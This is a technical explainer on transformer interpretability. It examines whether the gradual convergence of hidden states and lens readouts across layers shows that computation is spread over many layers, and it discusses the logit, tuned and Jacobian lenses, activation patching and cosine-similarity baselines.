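# Distributed and concentrated computation in transformer layers: what the gradual convergence of hidden states shows

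## What do convergence and distributed computation mean in a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this by passing vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers, from a dozen in the smallest well-studied models to nearly a hundred in large ones. Researchers can take the vector after any layer and decode it into a prediction as if that layer were the last. From the first layer to the last, these predictions often approach the final one gradually. The words "approach" and "spread" can each mean several things, and whether the computation itself is spread over many layers, as some readers conclude from this pattern, depends on which meanings are used. In the spread these readers have in mind, no small group of layers does the decisive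 part.

### From text to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A table called the embedding supplies a starting vector for each token. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, that vector has 1,600 entries. Each token position has one vector throughout, and the layers change the values of its entries but not the number of entries.

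Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The second part is the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), a small network that processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that much later work has adopted. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector at a position is always a running total of the original embedding and every output so far. This running total is the residual stream. Its value after layer l is the hidden state h_l, and one equation describes how it changes:

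h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

The added term f_l(h_(l-1)) is the layer update. The notation hides the fact that attention also draws on the hidden states at earlier positions. In the common "pre-norm" design, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out for the Llama and Qwen models, the update is the sum of an attention output a_l and an MLP output m_l:

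a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_(l-1)))

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(h_(l-1) + a_l))

f_l(h_(l-1)) = a_l + m_l

Norm stands for normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard size. The usual version today, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Only the copy that goes into the block is normalised, so the residual stream itself can grow from layer to layer while every block still receives input on the same scale.

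After the last layer, L, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix W, which yields one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to give probabilities:

prediction = softmax(W Norm(h_L))

Applying the update equation repeatedly gives the final state as a sum, h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_L. Each layer's term is a function of the hidden state before it, so removing f_3 also changes all the later terms. The sum therefore doesn't divide the computation into separate shares, one per layer, and the size of a layer's term is a poor measure of how much depends on that layer.

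### Two kinds of convergence

State convergence means that the hidden state becomes more similar, as a vector, to the final hidden state. Readout convergence means that the distribution decoded from the hidden state becomes more similar to the model's final prediction. The second kind needs a readout, a method for turning an intermediate state into a distribution, and the simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to h_l. The usual measures are these:

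- Cosine similarity (for states): the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
- Angle (for states): the arccosine of the cosine similarity.
- KL divergence (for readouts): the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), where p is a token's final probability and q its decoded probability. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.
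- Rank of the final top token (for readouts): the place in the decoded distribution of the token that the model will eventually put first.

The hidden state and the prediction decoded from it can change by very different amounts. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rotation of the hidden state can swap their order. Elhage and colleagues found that the output matrix mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so the state can also change a lot with little effect on the prediction.

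Both kinds of convergence also depend on how a model encodes its intermediate results. In *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist (2020) imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the intermediate vectors would decode to nonsense and would not drift towards the final vector. So a model could do the same work in the same layers without showing either kind of convergence.

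KL divergence is commonly mistaken for a distance, but it changes when the two distributions are swapped and does not obey the triangle inequality. For this reason, after comments from readers, nostalgebraist added a warning to the post that the picture of a distribution moving smoothly along a path to its destination was misleading. Similarity to the next layer's state is also commonly confused with similarity to the final state, but only the latter measures convergence. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports high cosine similarity between adjacent layers in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but the small differences accumulate until the final state has low similarity to the early ones. High similarity between adjacent layers also does not mean that a layer repeats what is already in the stream. In the OPT models, *Deja Vu* (2023) found a cosine similarity near 1 between the stream before and after a block,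 but near 0 between the stream and the block's own output. The output pointed in a nearly unrelated direction, but it was much shorter than the stream and so barely changed the stream's direction.

### Concentrated and distributed computation

These measures compare vectors or distributions, but whether a computation is concentrated or distributed depends on which layers causally affect the prediction, and how. A computation is concentrated (many papers say "localised") when its decisive step happens in one layer or a few adjacent layers, and distributed when many layers contribute causally. The difference is one of degree and can vary with the task. For example, a model might recall a capital city in a narrow band of layers but use most of its layers to set the tone of a reply.

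Researchers test for a causal contribution by changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes. Ablation does this by removing a component. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which for a whole layer is the same as skipping it, so h_l = h_(l-1). Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many inputs, on the grounds that later parts of the network may rely on that average and that zero is not a special value for them.

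Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an internal state with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves internal states, such as the MLP outputs. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one layer's MLP output with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Repeating this for each layer shows where the swap affects the prediction. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Patching in states from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language of the text, and might show nothing about landmarks.

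What patching tests depends on its direction. Copying a state from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the other way tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can disagree. If an output needs both A and B, restoring only one does not restore the output, but corrupting either one breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, corrupting only one has no visible effect, even though both were contributing. A layer that seems dispensable when tested alone may therefore still contribute, and ruling this out requires joint interventions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that using a different metric or method of corrupting the input could lead to a different interpretation.

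The hidden state h_20 contains whatever the first twenty layers put there. If patching the whole state changes the answer, the relevant information was present by layer 20, but any of those layers may have produced it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which patches the residual stream at the last token position one layer at a time, notes that its curves identify the information available at a state and do not necessarily show where that information was computed.

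### Composition, refinement and averaging

Even if interventions show that many layers contribute, the layers might do so in very different ways. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three: compositional assembly, procedural assembly and ensemble averaging. This report calls them composition, refinement and averaging.

In composition, later layers depend on results that earlier ones computed. The standard small example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in attention-only transformers with two layers. Suppose the text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later. A head in the first layer has already recorded at each position which token came just before it, so the position of B contains the record "preceded by A". At the new A, a head in the second layer attends to the position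 with that record and raises the probability that B comes next. The second head depends on the records written by the first, and induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

Refinement means taking small successive steps along one smooth path. For example, suppose a network should shrink a number by smooth exponential decay to about 0.368 of its starting value. Ten layers that each remove a tenth of what remains leave 0.349 of it, and a hundred layers that each remove a hundredth leave 0.366. Using more layers with smaller steps approximates the same path more closely.

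Layers can reach an accurate result by averaging their estimates, without building on each other's results. Suppose the correct logit for some token is 2, and 25 layers each estimate it with independent errors of typical size 1. If each layer adds one twenty-fifth of its estimate to the residual stream, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by 0.2.

Removing one layer has different consequences in these examples. Without the first head, the induction mechanism fails outright. The decay stops one step short, and the average loses one twenty-fifth of its total. Ablating a single layer can thus help to tell composition from the other two, although a backup component may mask the damage. A more direct test for composition, which *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses, subtracts one layer's update from the input of a later layer and measures how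 much the later layer's own update changes. To tell refinement from averaging, Liu and colleagues look at the angle between successive updates. On a smooth path neighbouring steps point in nearly the same direction, whereas estimates with unrelated errors can point in quite different ones. (Their measurements favour averaging for most layers of the language models they studied.)

Redundancy is harder to identify by ablation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) points out that when removing any single unit has little effect, the model may hold many copies of one computation, or it may hold one computation that no unit carries alone. The paper found the second case at layers 9 and 10 of its model, where each operation drew on 15 to 40 units and the best single unit matched it only loosely. Such a computation is spread across the width of a layer but could still be concentrated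 in depth, since all of its units could sit in one or two layers.

### Specialised components can span many layers

Researchers often contrast gradual refinement with specialised parts. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describe a tension between the "iterative inference" hypothesis, that each layer moves the prediction slightly closer to its final form, and the "circuit" hypothesis, that particular components have distinct roles. The first hypothesis fits distributed computation, but the second does not imply concentrated computation, as one of the best-studied circuits shows.

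Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, picks "Mary" as the next word when a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to". They traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads, or 1.1% of all pairings of a head with a token position. When they mean-ablated every head outside this set, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name, measured by the difference between the two names' logits. The mechanism is therefore highly specialised, but its stages are spread across much of the network, and each uses the output of the one before. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers heads in layers 9 and 10 away from "John", and these copy "Mary"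 into the prediction.

The count of 26 excludes the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues did not analyse in detail, though removing all of them after the first layer destroyed the behaviour. The circuit also has redundancy. When the researchers knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. By the definitions above, this computation is distributed, mainly through composition, even though it involves only a small minority of heads.

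### The inference in premises

With these terms in place, the reasoning from gradual convergence to distributed computation takes three lines:

1. The hidden states, or the predictions decoded from them, converge gradually on their final values.
2. Gradual change means that each layer does a little of the work.
3. So the computation is distributed over many layers.

*interpreting GPT* reports that the decoded distributions "gradually converge" and suggests that a model will tend to "spread out" a computation over as many layers as it can. The post bases the second claim partly on a separate argument about how transformers are trained. Many readers infer the second claim directly from the first.

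The first premise is an empirical claim, and it may hold for only one of readouts and hidden states. The second infers a claim about causes from a measure of similarity, and no definition of convergence guarantees that inference. Even if the conclusion is true, it leaves open whether the layers compose, refine or average.

The second premise also competes with another interpretation of the same kind of data. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) measured cosine similarities above 95% between neighbouring layers late in the part of the network that it associates with reasoning. It labelled those layers "idle", on the view that a layer that changes the state so little adds little new information. Small changes between layers can therefore be interpreted as evidence that every layer does its share or that some layers do almost nothing, and similarity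 scores alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

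## How gradually do a transformer's predictions form?

The claim that a transformer's predictions converge gradually goes back to a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. Researchers have since measured this convergence in many other models and with several other readouts. Most find that predictions improve with depth, but their results differ on how much of the improvement happens in the early and middle layers. Much of that difference comes from the readouts they used.

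### The logit lens on GPT-2

The logit lens decodes a hidden state as if no layers came after it:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(W Norm(h_l))

At the last layer, the decoded distribution is the model's own prediction, so only the distributions at earlier layers can differ from it. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The plots show the top token at every second layer, the rank of the model's final top token, and the KL divergence from the final prediction.

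In the earlier layers, the top tokens were often wrong but plausible. After "model with 175", "million" ranked first until a comma replaced it (the abstract has "billion"). After the fragment "aut", "oreceptor" ranked first before "oregressive" did. By the middle layers, the final layer's top token was usually among the leading candidates, even where another token still ranked higher. The KL divergence fell smoothly.

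The first layer was an exception. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, so decoding the embedding returns roughly the input token. After a single layer, the decoded distribution was already more like the final prediction than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early layers resembling the input and late layers the output.

The choice of measure exaggerated this jump. The plots used KL(final || layer), which weights each token by its final probability. This divergence is very large for the decoded embedding, which puts nearly all its probability on the input token and almost none on the tokens that are likely in the final prediction. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 each in the final prediction and 0.999999 and 0.000001 in the decoded embedding. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 6.2 in the direction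 the plots used and 0.7 in the other.

Along with a warning that KL divergence is not a distance, nostalgebraist added plots of KL(input || layer), a measure that depends mostly on how much probability each layer still gives to the input token. These plots still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. Many input tokens also kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the first layer had not erased the input as thoroughly as the original plots suggested.

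GPT-2, the first model studied with the logit lens, already had exceptions to gradual convergence, because some of its predictions formed late. One prompt began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and continued "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers, even though the model only had to copy it from the previous sentence. At the earlier position, where "plasma" was the input, the added plots showed that the word was unusually well preserved. nostalgebraist guessed that this might be how the model keeps rare words available for copying. In another example, where a text repeated itself exactly, the repetition appeared in the readouts only in the upper half of the network.

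### Where the logit lens fails

The lens works less well on many other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, on the paper's sample text, the readouts made no sense before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer.

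The earliest layers may decode to the input token partly because the model uses the same matrix for input and output. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, offer this explanation for the same pattern in Mamba, a recurrent language model. But sharing a matrix cannot be enough, since GPT-2 also shares one and its readouts stop matching the input token after one layer.

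The logit lens also systematically favours some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its decoded distributions over many positions and compared the result with the average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the average predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. Much of the apparent change in GPT-Neo's predictions across layers could therefore be a bias in the logit lens that disappears near the final layer.

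### The tuned lens

To repair these faults, Belrose and colleagues first added a constant vector b_l for each layer, which stands in for the later updates that the logit lens leaves out. Decoding h_l directly amounts to setting all those updates to zero. This has the same drawback as zero ablation, since the model may rely on their average.

The other correction deals with changes in how the model encodes information. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states, which record how the entries vary together, and found that they became less alike the further apart two layers were. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. A matrix A_l for each layer translates the state into the format that the output matrix expects. Together the two corrections give the tuned lens:

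TunedLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The training works as follows:

1. Freeze the language model, and start with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, so that the tuned lens begins as the logit lens.
2. Run text through the model and record its hidden states and final predictions.
3. Adjust A_l and b_l to reduce the KL divergence between the final prediction and the decoded one.
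4. Repeat for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, then test the lens on other text.

The lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the actual next word, so training does not reward it for learning things about language that the model has not learned.

Belrose and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability of the correct token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. Its perplexity also fell with each layer. A lens trained for one layer worked only modestly worse on nearby layers, so the encoding seems to change slowly with depth.

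Paulo and colleagues repeated the measurement on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent model, and the perplexity of the tuned lens again fell steadily with depth. The smooth curve is therefore not unique to transformers. Mamba and RWKV do not use the transformer's attention mechanism, but their layers also add updates to a residual stream.

### What a tuned-lens curve measures

The tuned lens shows how well a layer-specific affine map can recover the final prediction from a hidden state, not whether the model has already made a prediction at that layer. If the hidden states at a layer contained nothing that such a map could use, training would push A_l towards zero, and b_l alone would produce the same distribution for every text. This distribution would be close to the average of all final predictions, so it would look like a reasonable first guess, with words such as "the"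 at the top.

Belrose and colleagues ran two experiments to check whether the lens relies on information that the model also uses. In the first, they searched the hidden state for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In the second, they replaced the ten most important directions in Pythia 160M with values from another text and checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction shifted in the same way. The shifts agreed better in later layers, so early readouts are the least reliable guide to how the rest of the network will process a state.

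A measurement that needs no trained lens also suggests that most layers help a little. The gradient of the loss at a hidden state is the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest, so an update that points against it should reduce the error. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found a negative cosine similarity between update and gradient at least 95% of the time at every layer. The similarities were much larger than chance would produce in a space with so many dimensions, but none exceeded 0.05 in size. Nearly every layer therefore moves the state in a helpful direction, but only a very small part of each update lies along that direction. This measurement does not show what the rest of the update does, though some of it may prepare information for later layers.

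### The Jacobian lens

When a model works through intermediate results, a lens trained to match the final prediction may learn to predict the likely final answer from information present in a state, before the model has computed that answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output in this way. The paper's alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses the causal effect of a state on what follows.

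Changing one entry of h_l slightly at position t changes the final hidden states at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is close to linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t), for all t' at or after t

JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(W Norm(J_l h_l))

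If J_l is the identity matrix, this reduces to the logit lens. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the words that a state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. It agreed closely with the logit lens in the last several layers, but it also recovered readable content from earlier layers where the logit lens did not. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers were absent from the readouts for roughly the first third of the network, then rose in the rankings together. 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

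The ranking of the correct answer therefore improved over many layers, while the top token changed from one intermediate result to the next. Measuring only similarity to the final prediction would show the improvement but not the order of the steps.

What can be read from a network's middle layers need not be an early version of the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" ranked first in the readout across a range of layers at one position inside the word "crookedly". In the final layers, the readout switched to the rest of that word.

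The method can list only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. The small set of lens directions active at a time accounted for at most 10% of the hidden states' variance. An early state that the method cannot read may still contain a lot of information that later layers use.

### Does every layer reduce the error equally?

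He and Su (2024) argue in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that every layer reduces prediction error by about the same factor.

Their measure of error differs from those above. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary list. For each layer, He and Su fitted a linear regression that estimates the number x of the next token from the hidden state. They then calculated the prediction residual, the fraction of the variation in these numbers that the regression leaves unexplained:

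PR = sum of (x - estimated x)² / sum of (x - mean x)²

A value of 1 means that the regression does no better than always answering with the mean, and 0 means that it is always right. The proposed law is that the residual shrinks by a constant factor ρ (rho), slightly below 1, from each layer to the next:

PR_l ≈ ρ^(l-1) × PR_1

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. He and Su found correlations between layer number and the log of the prediction residual stronger than -0.98 in GPT-1, GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B, several of Microsoft's phi models, RWKV and Mamba. The pattern comes from training. In Pythia-1B the residual could rise with depth before training began, and the law appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. The law did not appear in T5. It was noisy in BERT and RoBERTa, even when He and Su tested them on filling in masked words, the task they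 learn in training.

The law is weaker evidence that layers contribute equally than it may seem. For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so the residual falls only to about 93% of its starting value over the eleven steps between the first and twelfth layers. When the total change is this small, a constant percentage reduction is almost indistinguishable from a constant absolute one. He and Su infer from the law that a model has reached half of its predictive ability at its middle layer, but for GPT-1 that is half of a 7% reduction in one kind of error.

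Layers can also contribute unequally even when the correlation is high. If the fall in log PR were proportional to depth raised to the power 1.5, the second half of the network would account for about 65% of the fall, and the correlation would still be about -0.99.

The result also depends on how the vocabulary is numbered. Common tokenisers add the most frequent combinations of characters to the vocabulary first, so common tokens tend to have low numbers. A hidden state could therefore lower the residual by indicating only whether the next token is common or rare. When He and Su shuffled the numbering, the residual still tended to fall with depth, but the law was no longer clear. The law also became unclear with some test texts, and noisier without an added normalisation step. The downward trend was more robust to these changes than the equal steps were. For each model, He and Su generally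 used whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation.

### Uneven convergence in Llama 3.1

Csordás and colleagues found a less even pattern in Llama 3.1, where the KL divergence of the logit lens's prediction from the final one falls mainly in the second half of the layers. This seems to contradict He and Su's results, which included the closely related Llama 3 8B.

The readout could explain much of the difference. He and Su fitted a new regression at every layer, which can pick up information in any linear format that layer uses. The logit lens applies the final output matrix at every layer, and early states may contain relevant information in a format that this matrix does not decode. The effect can be large. In GPT-Neo, the tuned lens found sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens produced nonsense. A late fall in logit-lens divergence might therefore partly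 mark the point where the model converts its results into output format.

The two studies also measured different quantities. One tracks a single number assigned to the token that actually comes next, and the other tracks the model's whole final distribution. Early layers could gradually determine whether the next token is common or rare, and later layers could determine which token it is. Both results would then be correct even with a perfect readout. To find out how much the readout contributes to the difference, one would have to apply the logit lens and a lens trained for each layer to the same model and text, and measure KL divergence for both.

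### Early guesses and later revisions

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied which tokens rank highest at each layer. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points as input. They then sorted the top-ranked tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia.

Very common tokens dominated the early layers' readouts. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first in more than 75% of readouts after the first layer, compared with about a third of final predictions. The other models showed a similar pattern. When one of these ten tokens ranked first after the first layer, a different token had replaced it by the final layer about 80% of the time. For tokens outside the thousand most common, this happened close to 100% of the time. Overall, Gupta and colleagues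 estimate that the models replace around 60 to 80% of early top tokens. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine" because the early layers produce statistically likely guesses, which the later layers revise using more of the context.

The logit lens gives the opposite result for the early layers, where most of its readouts were tokens outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early states. Most of the vocabulary consists of these rarer tokens, so a roughly random readout would usually be one of them.

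But a tuned lens with little usable information will favour common words for the reason given above, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether this explained their result. The average probability the lens gave to common tokens matched their average in the final predictions, but a lens that returned the average distribution for every text would also pass this test. In a more informative test, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B while reducing the influence of the token "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the frequency of "the" in the lens's training data produced the result, although the test covered only one token.

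Even if the lens is accurate, calling an early layer's top prediction a "guess" can mislead. If the first layer's top prediction is "the" for most passages, that layer has done little to distinguish between them. When the final prediction is also "the", the match may be luck, just as a forecast of "no rain" is often right in a dry country.

### Two phases in multiple-choice questions

Gupta and colleagues found more structure when the possible answers were limited. They gave the models four worked examples and then a new question, either from MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, or from a sentiment test with the options "positive" and "negative". The valid options rose to the top of the readout in the first half of the network, and their order changed in the second half. On MMLU the top option kept switching, while on the sentiment task "positive" was ahead on average until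 the last layer. Two further tasks, on whether one sentence implies another and whether two sentences are paraphrases, gave similar results.

Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to check these phases without relying on the lens. They took the hidden state at the position where the model was about to answer a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU exam question. When they patched an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they patched a layer after a transition around the middle of the network, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

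The patched state must therefore determine the type of answer by that depth. As explained earlier, patching a whole hidden state does not identify which layers produced this information. The experiment does show that a change with a clear effect on behaviour can happen over a limited range of layers, while average ranks improve over a longer range.

Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to predict where the transition would fall, taking the first layer at which all the valid options ranked above all other tokens. This prediction matched the patching results in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but was too late in Llama3-8B, where words that were not valid options, such as "neutral", also ranked highly in the middle-layer readouts. Such mismatches matter because studies of gradual convergence usually have no patching experiment to check the lens against.

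### Smooth averages and individual predictions

The depth at which a prediction forms also depends on the word. Gupta and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which each have 32 layers. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top in the readout at around layer 5 on average, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Later tokens in a multi-token factual answer also need fewer layers, as "York" does once the model has produced "New". In three-token answers from Pythia-6.9B, the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12.

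Belrose and colleagues also found that harder questions, those that Pythia 12B took longer to learn, tended to need more layers. For each question, they recorded the layer after which the model's top answer stopped changing and the point in training after which its answer stopped changing. The two were positively correlated on all eleven tasks for which they report results, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66.

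An average over thousands of tokens would improve gradually even if every token's prediction changed abruptly, as long as the changes happened at different layers for different tokens. The tuned lens's perplexity curves and He and Su's residuals are such averages. They show that a typical state deeper in the network contains more accessible information about the output, but the prediction for any single token may follow a much more uneven path, as it did for "plasma".

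In the middle layers, predictions converge gradually on average, and tuned-lens results support this in several model families. But the top token can change several times, and in some models the logit lens decodes almost nothing sensible until late layers. The evidence for gradual convergence is weaker in the early layers. Tuned-lens predictions improve from layer to layer there, but they start close to what a lens would return with no information about the text, and most of their top tokens are later replaced. Logit-lens and Jacobian-lens readouts of these layers are also often uninterpretable. Early layers may do a great deal of computation that none of these lenses can express as a next-token prediction.

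## How similar would hidden states be if every layer did unrelated work?

Comparing hidden states directly as vectors avoids the problem of choosing a lens. But each hidden state is a running total, which becomes more like its final value as terms are added, whatever the terms are. Hidden states would therefore converge by a large and easily calculated amount even if every layer did unrelated work.

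### Adding orthogonal updates

Suppose each of L layers adds an update of the same length s, every update is at right angles to all the others, and the embedding is too short to matter. No update then repeats, extends or cancels any part of another. The right angles are a fairly natural assumption, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size.

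The similarity between the state after layer l and the final state follows in three steps:

1. The dot product of any two different updates is zero, so the squared length of h_l is the sum of l squared lengths, or l s².
2. The final state is h_l plus the later updates, which are all at right angles to h_l. The dot product of h_l and h_L is therefore also l s².
3. Dividing by the two lengths, s√l and s√L, gives the cosine:

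cos(h_l, h_L) = √(l/L)

With 32 layers, the cosine similarity with the final state is 0.50 at layer 8, 0.71 at layer 16 and 0.87 at layer 24. By the same argument, the similarity between the states after layers i and j is √(i/j) when i < j, so it is 0.97 for layers 16 and 17. Adding unrelated updates is therefore enough to make hidden states converge smoothly and neighbouring states nearly identical.

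This changes what the "idle" label means in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, where one plot applies it to layers 23 to 28. If every layer made an orthogonal update of equal size, neighbouring states would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 at that depth, and above 0.95 from layer 10 onwards. A score of 0.95 late in a network is therefore compatible with every layer adding something entirely new. Researchers who use such scores to choose which layers to remove face the same difficulty. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that the scores often correlate only weakly or moderately with the performance a model loses.

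### Unequal and correlated updates

If the updates are orthogonal but differ in length, the later ones are still at right angles to h_l. Counting the embedding as one more term, the cosine is simply the ratio of the two lengths:

cos(h_l, h_L) = |h_l| / |h_L|

In the 48-layer GPT-2, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. If the updates are orthogonal, this growth delays convergence, whereas a long embedding makes even the early states resemble the final one. A single very long update makes the similarity to the final state jump, whether or not that update matters to the prediction. For example, if layer 12 of 32 writes an update ten times as long as each of the others, the cosine with the final state rises from 0.29 to 0.92 at that layer.

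Correlations between updates also change the curve. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the cosine between neighbouring layers' updates averages about -0.2 over a large body of text, so on average each layer partly reverses the previous layer's update. The last row of this table uses that value for neighbours and zero for all other pairs. Every row describes a 32-layer network, and updates have equal length except in the second row.

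| Assumption | Layer 8 and final | Layer 16 and final | Layer 24 and final | Layers 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal updates | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Orthogonal, stream grows 4.5% per layer | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Orthogonal, embedding five times as long as an update | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Every pair of updates has cosine 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Neighbouring updates have cosine -0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

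The shape of a similarity curve alone cannot show how the layers' updates are related. A cosine of 0.1 between updates has a large effect because it applies to all 496 pairs of layers, but an embedding with a large norm produces almost the same similarities when the updates are uncorrelated. Layers that partly cancel their neighbours' updates are also hard to distinguish from layers whose updates are unrelated.

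### Effective depth in sixteen models

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared trained models with a baseline of this kind. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each passage, which gave one vector per passage at every layer. To compare two layers, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

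CKA(H, H') = ‖H'ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ × ‖H'ᵀH'‖)

The rows of H and H' are the passages' vectors at the two layers, with each column's mean subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when passages with similar states at one layer also have similar states at the other. Rotating all of a layer's vectors doesn't change CKA, so it would still detect the hidden convergence in nostalgebraist's imagined GPT-2, whose layers rotate the stream. For the same reason, CKA misses any computation that consists only of such a rotation.

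With ρ(k) for the average CKA of layers that are k apart, Gahtan and colleagues define effective depth as

D_eff = L / (1 + 2 × sum of (1 - k/L) ρ(k)), for k from 1 to L - 1

Statisticians use a formula of the same form to estimate how many independent observations a correlated series is equivalent to. D_eff equals L if the states at different layers are unrelated, and 1 if CKA is 1 for every pair of layers.

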